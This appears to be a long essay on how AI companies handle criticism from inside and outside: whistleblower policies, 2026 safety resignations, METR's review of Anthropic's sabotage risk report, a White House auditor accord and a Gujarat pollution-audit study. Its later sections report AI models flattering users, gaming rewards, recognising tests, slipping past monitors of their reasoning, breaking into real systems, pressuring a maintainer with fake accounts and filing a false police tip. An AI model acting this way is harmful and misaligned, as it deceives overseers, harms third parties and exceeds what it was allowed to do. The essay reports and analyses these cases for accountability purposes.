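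Even Grassley's bill may not cover the original threat, that a company would take back a critic's equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think a court might read the bill either way on this point, and they want Congress to add a sentence that settles it. They also worry about outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, and about employees who report violations of state AI laws.

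The law is also limited because retaliation is very hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either, so some of them may keep quiet whatever the truth is.

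The Information reports that OpenAI, its rival Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and others lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, so one might have expected the company to welcome such protections.

### Who reads a report

Both companies now publish rules for internal complaints. OpenAI published its first version in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI revised the policy on 12 January 2026, and safety concerns that an employee escalates now go to the Compliance team (OpenAI, 2026). In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's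 own rules for managing catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, describes the policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

| | OpenAI, safety concerns | Anthropic, breaches of its scaling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the report | The Compliance team, with experts on the subject | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer |
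| Can it be anonymous? | Yes, through an "Integrity Line" | Yes, through a tool from an outside firm |
| Who can take it further | Senior leadership, an internal safety group or a committee of the board | The officer or the president |
| Who must answer | Compliance, which tells the employee when the review is over | AIWI describes no duty to reply by a set date |

OpenAI's policy is broader, since it covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm people. But OpenAI treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns and does not consider their review a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and if the answer is yes, the matter can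 end there. The State Department's Dissent Channel at least requires a substantive reply.

OpenAI also advises employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was "made with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate". If it was, their disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This advice is sensible for everyday disputes, but Niebuhr's powerful nation could have answered yes to all three questions about the demand it made on its ally. An employee who follows the advice will notice bad faith more easily than overconfidence.

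Anthropic's policy lets employees report that a colleague has broken the scaling rules, but it doesn't cover complaints that the rules are too weak. In December 2025 the officer who received the reports was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. He and Anthropic's president are both senior executives of the company they would be judging.

AIWI cites SEC figures that give employees reason to be careful about any internal channel. About 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, but so had 95 per cent of the people in documented cases of retaliation. Much of this difference may arise because a company cannot punish an employee for a report it doesn't know about. Anonymity helps protect employees from retaliation, though on a team of five people the content of a complaint may reveal who wrote it.

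### From February to September 2026

Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, quoted in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*, he said he was proud of his work there but had often seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". This remark is close to Niebuhr's view of institutions, but it is too general for an outsider to check. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, objected more specifically to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, because people tell it about their illnesses and marriages and advertisers could exploit this.

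On 28 July, employees of several companies that train the most capable AI models published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems could design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) links the statement to the Hugging Face break-in, which had alarmed people in all the laboratories.

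The list of signatures grew quickly at first. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. By September there were roughly 1,400.

This is hard to call dissent, because the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They were criticising the situation all the companies were in and asking somebody else to change it. Yet *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), recorded that 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Some may have wanted only to avoid attention online. But if nearly a quarter of the signers preferred anonymity for a request that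 their own bosses might endorse, a complaint about those bosses would presumably be much harder to sign.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after about three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) He said that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but had convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

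Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10 per cent within a decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his remark that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

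On 11 September Joe Benton, a former manager on Anthropic's safety staff, said that he had left two weeks earlier. He thought AI companies were investing too little in safety, and that one of them could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted more transparency and independent safeguards, and planned to pursue both from outside. His proposal bears most directly on Niebuhr's worry about judging one's own case, because it would not depend on the companies being humble.

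### What the companies did next

OpenAI more or less agreed with the July letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow down, though Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that no lab felt able to slow down alone.

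By 9 September both companies had taken steps to pause some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Nolan says this was partly a response to concerns employees had raised. It may have been, but the incidents alone would have been reason enough to pause, and they probably alarmed executives for the same reasons they alarmed staff. The pauses also began before Coxon resigned. OpenAI, meanwhile, had started on 28 August to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

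In response to Coxon, an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about the risks, that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that it had been the first laboratory to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't address Coxon's complaint that Anthropic relied too much on being more responsible than its rivals. Eleven weeks later, at the end of November, the company announced a delay in training its next model. Given that gap, and because many others had also been pressing for caution, the order of events can't show whose advice the company took.

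### Sincerity and marketing

Critics suspect that these warnings serve the companies' interests. A company whose staff say its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Frightened politicians may then pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026.

Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his equity would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The warnings could also have hurt the company. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, said Anthropic's share sale should wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026)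 says he signed the July letter only because he agreed with it, and vouches for the other signers he knows.

This evidence is weaker for executives, who keep their shares and could gain from the regulation. But the belief is not limited to people who own shares in AI companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not far from researchers' estimates before most investors had heard of Anthropic.

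A sincere warning can be good advertising, and it can also be mistaken. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with about a million for Sharma's letter and 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024, but these figures don't show whether the warnings were right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to the public having turned against data centres. He adds that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether it is true or false.

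### Leaving, staying and keeping secrets

Someone who resigns can no longer object internally. Resignations may also leave fewer critics behind, as at the State Department. But in September, one exit also prompted what Hirschman calls voice, as Hubinger and Marks, who both stayed, were explicitly answering Coxon's post. Coxon may not have given up much influence, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Benton had managed a team, so the company probably lost more when he left, and it is too early to tell whether he will achieve more outside.

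Companies also have a fair objection to employees who take disputes public. A researcher may know how to get around a model's safeguards, and publishing that could help criminals. In announcing the January policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids unless the law protects the disclosure. It lets staff go to government agencies without telling the company first.

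The Right to Warn signers accepted most of this, since their third principle protects trade secrets. The September statements were also compatible with it. Hubinger revealed no technical method when he gave his estimate of the danger and said that the company had no plan. An investor might have preferred to keep the lack of a plan quiet, but the public would need to know about it, and the disclosure would hardly help a rival. Harder cases will come when the evidence for a danger is confidential. An employee could then go to a regulator, but an agency may have no power to act on a warning about something legal. The signers wrote their fourth principle for this situation, but American law still offers little protection to anyone who follows it.

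### When a company tolerates its critics

There is no public sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger or Marks. An American diplomat who publicly said the secretary of state had no plan to prevent a catastrophe could not count on the same treatment. This tolerance has some value even if nothing else changes, because other employees learn that they can speak, and governments learn what the company's own experts think.

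However, it is not an abatement, and it could become what Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. Anthropic can also agree with nearly everything Hubinger wrote and carry on, because it has long said that AI is dangerous and gives the danger as a reason why careful people should build it. His frankness may even count in the company's favour and make carrying on feel more acceptable, as disclosure may have done for the advisers in Cain's experiment.

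In Niebuhr's terms, a company that knowingly builds something dangerous to prevent something worse has made a tragic choice, not an ironic one. Its pretension, if it has one, is the belief that its own people can be trusted with the danger more than anyone else. Coxon challenged that belief. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but said that Anthropic was trying its best, and Marks described the fear of less responsible competitors without saying whether it was justified. If rival companies each hold this belief, each has a reason to go faster, and their confidence in their own responsibility would help cause the disaster they fear, which would be irony in the full sense. Anthropic may be right that it is more careful than the others, but its employees are badly placed to judge.

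An outsider would want to know whether an objection from inside has ever stopped or changed something that the executives wanted to do. AIWI asks companies to publish how many internal reports they receive, how many people report anonymously, how often retaliation follows and what happened to the complaints. As of December 2025, no AI company did so regularly. Anthropic had informally given METR, an outside evaluation group, some figures on the use of its reporting channel, and it has promised internal and external reviews of its reporting policy.

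## Outside critics of AI developers

An outside critic of an AI company can publish whatever he likes, but he may have little to publish, because the evidence is inside the company and employees who think the company is overconfident cannot publish most of what they know.

How much an outside critic can achieve depends on what he can see, who pays him, who controls what he publishes and who has to answer him. Suppose a ferry company pays its inspector's fee and he can board only when the company invites him. He may be honest, but passengers shouldn't put much trust in his certificate.

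Critics of AI developers vary widely on these points. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Six American companies have promised to hire auditors in an accord with the White House. Pope Leo XIV also criticises AI developers, but is further removed from them.

| | What the critic can see | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who must answer |
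|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic in 2025 | Secret material that Anthropic agrees to share | METR's donors | METR, after Anthropic checks for confidential material | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | British taxpayers | The institute, within its agreements with companies | Nobody |
| Auditors under the accord | The company's internal controls | The company | The auditors report to the company's board | A committee of the board, by a voluntary pledge |
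| Pope Leo XIV | Whatever is public, or people tell him | The Catholic Church | The pope | Nobody |

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which considered whether its own models might work against it, for example by quietly spoiling safety research and so contributing to a later catastrophe. The report called the risk from the models then in use "very low, but not fully negligible". The main reasons were that Claude Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide what it had done on them, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals.

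Anthropic released two reviews along with the study. Two of its employees, one of them Evan Hubinger, wrote the first. METR wrote the second.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what its staff saw. They started in August with an uncut draft of the risk report. Anthropic also gave them its employees' review, samples of data from its tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that the company knew of no unusual reason why the test results might mislead.

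METR wanted to check these answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR arrange private interviews, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's in all important respects. This gives the answers some support, but a single interview would probably not expose a company that was hiding something.

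The public saw less than METR did. Anthropic cut passages about how it trains its models and filters the data, how model generations differ, and how its internal research is going. METR thought the cuts were fair, since the details could have helped competitors, and confirmed that the public version marked each cut. It also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about one body of evidence that METR considered important. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to METR's list of assumptions, and it could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into the newer models.

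Readers therefore had to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic on many points. METR's staff said openly that their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected to how confidently Anthropic had ruled out hidden bad motives. Anthropic had argued that a model would have to reason about concealing such motives, and that people monitoring its reasoning would probably notice. METR thought concealment might be more like an instinct, which would leave little trace. It also thought Anthropic had underestimated the chance that the model could recognise tests, which would make good behaviour in them weaker evidence. These doubts slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, though it still considered such concealment unlikely in so limited a model.

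The published review contains twelve objections, three of which METR classed as significant. In several, METR complains that Anthropic was unclear, and in most of the others that its evidence was less reassuring than it had said. None of the objections is that Anthropic worried too much. Niebuhr would have expected this pattern from an organisation judging its own case. But reviewers who are looking for danger are also more likely to notice false reassurance than false alarm, so the pattern is weak evidence that Anthropic was biased.

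### What the review changed

An earlier draft of METR's review had 23 objections, six of them significant. Anthropic revised its study to address many of the objections. The final review had twelve, some of them new.

Researchers often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This is less useful if training has rewarded the model for writing reasoning that looks good, because it may have learned to leave out whatever looks bad. METR asked whether Anthropic's training had put any such pressure on the models, and Anthropic at first indicated that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the study and later published information about how it was dealing with the problem.

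Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. The company seems to have been overconfident about its own training, and it found this out because a non-hostile critic asked a second question. It then gave up a specific claim. This abatement was small but real, and METR could check at least part of it by comparing the drafts.

The stakes were low, though, because customers were already using both models in the study, and Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations it might have in future. METR could get the company to change what it wrote about Opus 4 but had no power to make it withdraw the model. An admission that delayed a product worth billions of dollars would be a harder test.

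METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the study or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its scaling policy. The question was sensible, because an outside critic can sometimes find out whether internal critics have been heard. But the answer came from Anthropic itself and covered only breaches of its own policy.

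### Who may publish

A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to read METR's 2025 review before publication. METR thought this was reasonable, given how much confidential material it had seen. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would check only for leaks and would not approve or reject its conclusions. Anthropic asked for no changes, and METR says it did not soften its tone or findings because of the arrangement.

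That seems to have worked, but it depended on both sides behaving well. If a company can block a review, a critic who expects trouble may leave out a harsh sentence before anyone asks, perhaps without realizing it.

METR has since obtained better terms for some of its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several companies, none of which had the right to approve it. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, but says the project was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

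METR has also continued to review Anthropic. In March 2026 METR (2026) published its assessment of the company's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR read five passages left out of the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models would automate AI research. Both times METR published a review of the original text and another of a revised text, and explained how they differed. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded, which they could not do in 2025.

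### Evaluators inside the building

In all these reviews, METR examined a report that Anthropic had written. METR could ask about things the report left out, but only if it suspected they existed.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI developer embed a team of outside evaluators, with continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and study both how it trains its models and the finished product. He names METR as a possible evaluator. In September he committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to make the others follow. By November the work had begun, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also calls for any future law on frontier AI to include embedded evaluators.

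Seating evaluators among a developer's staff could help a great deal. They may overhear that an experiment went badly, or notice that a team has stopped running a test, without relying on employees to volunteer for interviews.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. A bank cannot send its supervisors away, but an AI company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave, at least until a law requires it to let them stay. Supervisors who share a building with the people they supervise may also come to share their views. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding against the firm, which the New York Fed denied.

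Many evaluators at an AI company will agree with the staff about how dangerous AI is. That agreement makes them informed and sympathetic critics, but it could also make them especially slow to question the belief that this company can be trusted with the danger.

### A government institute

The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need fees or donations. Its staff can also work with the security services, which helps when they test whether a model can provide dangerous information about weapons and the results are too sensitive to publish.

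But a government has its own interests. In February 2025, ministers gave the institute its present name and announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. A government that hopes to buy from a company, or to attract its investment, may be reluctant to publish bad news about it. Official critics also make mistakes. In July 2026, a model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests.

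Britain is also in much the same position as Niebuhr's weaker allies. Most of the companies it wants to examine are American, and it can only ask them for access.

### The White House accord

The US government has more power over these companies, but so far it has mostly asked them to examine themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls" and an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work. A board committee at each company would consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

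The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether it is complying.

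All of this remains voluntary, and Stan points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company will meet the deadline if it signs a contract with an auditor by the end of the year, even if the auditor has found out nothing almost a year later.

An auditor who checks a company against "internal standards" that the company wrote can tell the board that the company breaks its own rules, but may have no reason to say that the rules are too weak. A company could therefore pass such an audit by setting rules that are easy to follow. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy also does not cover complaints that the company's rules are too weak.

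The accord has some value. Six bitter competitors have publicly accepted that someone else should look at their controls, and backing out will be embarrassing. The signers also wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress does this, today's auditors will at least have learned how to do the work. But the accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and there is good evidence from another industry that this can cause problems.

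### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor. The state's High Court, which created the system, added some sensible safeguards. For example, an auditor may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report.

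Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

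1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept him.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. This was enough to cover the cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges revisited the factories without warning and repeated 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

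Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in the smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were over it. Auditors also tended to report readings just under the limit, presumably because a spotless result would have cost more to document and a bad one would have upset the client.

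| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' smoke readings just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' smoke readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports. Some firms audited factories under both the old and the new rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed how firms reported, rather than that more honest firms had signed up for the new scheme.

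The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, and most of the reduction was at the dirtiest ones. Their owners had good reason to worry, because the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

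Ending clients' power to choose and pay their auditors may be enough to make auditors tell the truth, but the experiment can't show this because the researchers made all their changes at once. They think the changes depended on each other. A factory could have bribed its assigned auditor if there had been no surprise visits, and auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency if they had not been assigned at random. Some evidence, though not from the random part of the design, also suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

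The trial also bears on Niebuhr's claim about awareness. Before it began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. An audit often cost less than the samples it was supposed to include, so some auditors were clearly not taking them. Industry had gone to court to have the audit requirement scrapped, complaining that the regulator ignored the reports. Despite this shared awareness, nobody gave anything up until the incentives changed.

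### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI auditors have a harder job in some respects. Smoke emissions have a legal limit, and two engineers with the same equipment should get about the same reading. There is no agreed limit for the risk that a model will sabotage its developer, and competent evaluators can disagree about that risk, as METR and Anthropic did. An auditor who wants to please a client can therefore slant his judgment without inventing any numbers, and it may be impossible to prove that he did.

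The market is also smaller. Six companies signed the accord, so an auditor who loses one of them as a client loses a sixth of that business. But an AI auditor might care more about his reputation than a cheap pollution auditor did, because journalists and governments will read whatever he publishes, though this helps only if he is allowed to publish.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, since it relied on donors in 2025 and did not charge companies for its evaluations. But it needs companies to give it access, and a company that disliked a review could share less the next time. Access can influence a critic much as a fee can, so Anthropic has some power over METR even if it has never used that power.

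A stronger accord might borrow from the Gujarat rules. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign the auditors. A second team could repeat some of the tests without notice. Random assignment would be awkward, because few organisations can do this work and companies worry about leaks, but rotating among three or four approved groups should be possible. The findings would also have to reach someone who can act on them. The accord's auditors report to the boards of the companies they audit, whereas Gujarat's factory owners reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

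### The pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV has no power to inspect AI developers or shut them down. His first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, is "Magnifica Humanitas" ("magnificent humanity"). According to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he signed it on 15 May 2026, published it ten days later, and presented it himself at the Vatican, which most popes have left to cardinals. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of "Rerum Novarum", Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIV chose his name partly with that letter in mind.

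Leo writes about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI, which requires more of AI developers than avoiding catastrophe. METR asked whether Claude might sabotage its developer. A model could be entirely safe in that sense and still leave people lonelier, or help an employer treat his staff like machine parts. An auditor would have nothing to report, because the company would have broken none of its own standards. A critic can help by asking what those standards are for, even if he has no technical experience.

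A pope claims to speak for the kind of judge Niebuhr wanted, one above a culture's own ideals, though Niebuhr, as a Protestant, would have had reservations about that claim. The Vatican does not sell AI or have contracts with its developers, so it is free to annoy them. But it has no way to make them reply, or to find out whether a company that says it agrees has changed anything.

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, attended the presentation along with other AI experts. Such contact can improve criticism, because a pope who talks to AI developers is less likely to condemn them for something they don't do. They are also more likely to listen to him if he has listened to them.

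But the company also benefits. A founder who sits in the audience while the pope speaks about human dignity appears to take the matter seriously without having to give anything up. Anthropic could treat the Vatican as the Johnson White House treated George Ball, always making time to listen respectfully but not changing course.

One man's attendance is too little evidence to show which of these is happening. It would be a good sign if the Vatican criticised an Anthropic product or practice by name and the company's founders still came to the next meeting. If its criticism stays so general that every developer can applaud it, the friendship has probably made the pope's job harder.

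## What AI developers have admitted and what they changed

Much of what the public knows about the faults of AI models comes from the companies' own admissions, because outside critics depend on what a company lets them see. An admission alone proves little, as the confessions of Soviet officials showed, so it helps to know who found the fault, how long the company took to disclose it and what the company gave up.

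### An update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered users, who posted examples of it praising ridiculous business ideas or congratulating someone for giving up medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and on 2 May published a detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

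OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of its users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test that measured flattery, so their unease was the only evidence against the update. OpenAI went with the good user results, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". It also thought that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made flattery more likely, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

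Niebuhr could have used this as an example of irony. OpenAI was very good at measuring what users liked, and it relied on that skill so heavily that it overruled the people who had noticed the problem. It admitted this quite specifically, withdrew the update, and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could in future block a release even if its metrics were good. Anyone could check that the update was gone, but it is much harder to tell whether a tester's unease has blocked a release since. OpenAI also had little choice about admitting the fault, because its users had already found it.

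### An apology to Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a statement of the values and character it tries to give the model in training. In it, Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. Anthropic also apologises to its models, if any of them "have been harmed or wronged by mistakes we've made already".

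Nobody had caught Anthropic in a particular wrong, so it could have kept quiet. But the first passage is more about civilisation than about Anthropic. The company adds that it takes full responsibility for its own actions but lists none that it would take back. It also remained under the commercial pressure, and sold shares to the public ten months later.

The "if" in Anthropic's apology recalls A. P. Smirnov, the old Bolshevik who did not deny his crimes, "if indeed there are any". Smirnov knew what he had done, but nobody knows whether it is possible to wrong a language model. Anthropic's "if" is therefore honest, but it also means that the company cannot name the wrong it should stop committing. It has promised to preserve the models it retires, which is a sensible and inexpensive precaution.

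### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic's admissions became much more specific in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. By 30 July Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The models were meant to attack a simulated network. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had left a connection open by mistake.

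That search covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records to show METR and disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

A rival's confession prompted the discovery of the first three cases. Anthropic found the fourth, and a gap in its own search, while preparing to show its records to METR, an outside critic.

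On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already conceded "a failure of operational security". It had relied largely on one layer of protection, and a big security drive that spring had overlooked tests run by outside partners. It also blamed the models, which may have explained away signs that the internet was real, which Anthropic calls "motivated reasoning", and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training had contributed. It had been creating practice tasks faster than it could vet them. A model could complete some of these tasks only by cheating, and staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about them.

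After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, with new monitors. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed some work, "but neither is stopping".

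Axios also mentions that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The transfer was part of the spring security drive, before the July disclosures. It is better evidence of sincerity in one respect, because the company was not under pressure from a scandal at the time.

The same is true of a smaller decision in February, when Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that it was gaming its rewards. The model had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers, and a company praised for candour could easily learn to do the same.

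### A British test and a false police tip

The UK AI Security Institute found a worse case in July, during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

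The model had behaved badly, but the institute bore some responsibility because it had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was its normal practice. According to AISI (2026), the institute has since tightened its security and monitoring and no longer provides internet access by default.

The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same situation. Better training may have corrected the fault, or the newer models may have recognised that they were in a test. If they recognised the test, they may behave well only when they think they are being tested.

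Two weeks earlier, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic had described less serious behaviour, such as submitting forms on real websites and getting round restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic told the White House and the agencies, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

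In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on random web pages on 18 July. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, found it in their records marked as spam and confirmed that no investigator had received it.

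The impact was small only because the website had filtered out the tip. The police took the incident more seriously than Anthropic had. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families", they said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic said it was changing how it trains its models, and Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a sacrifice because it makes realistic testing harder for a company whose customers want models that can use the web.

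| Fault | Who found it | From the event to disclosure | What the organisation gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
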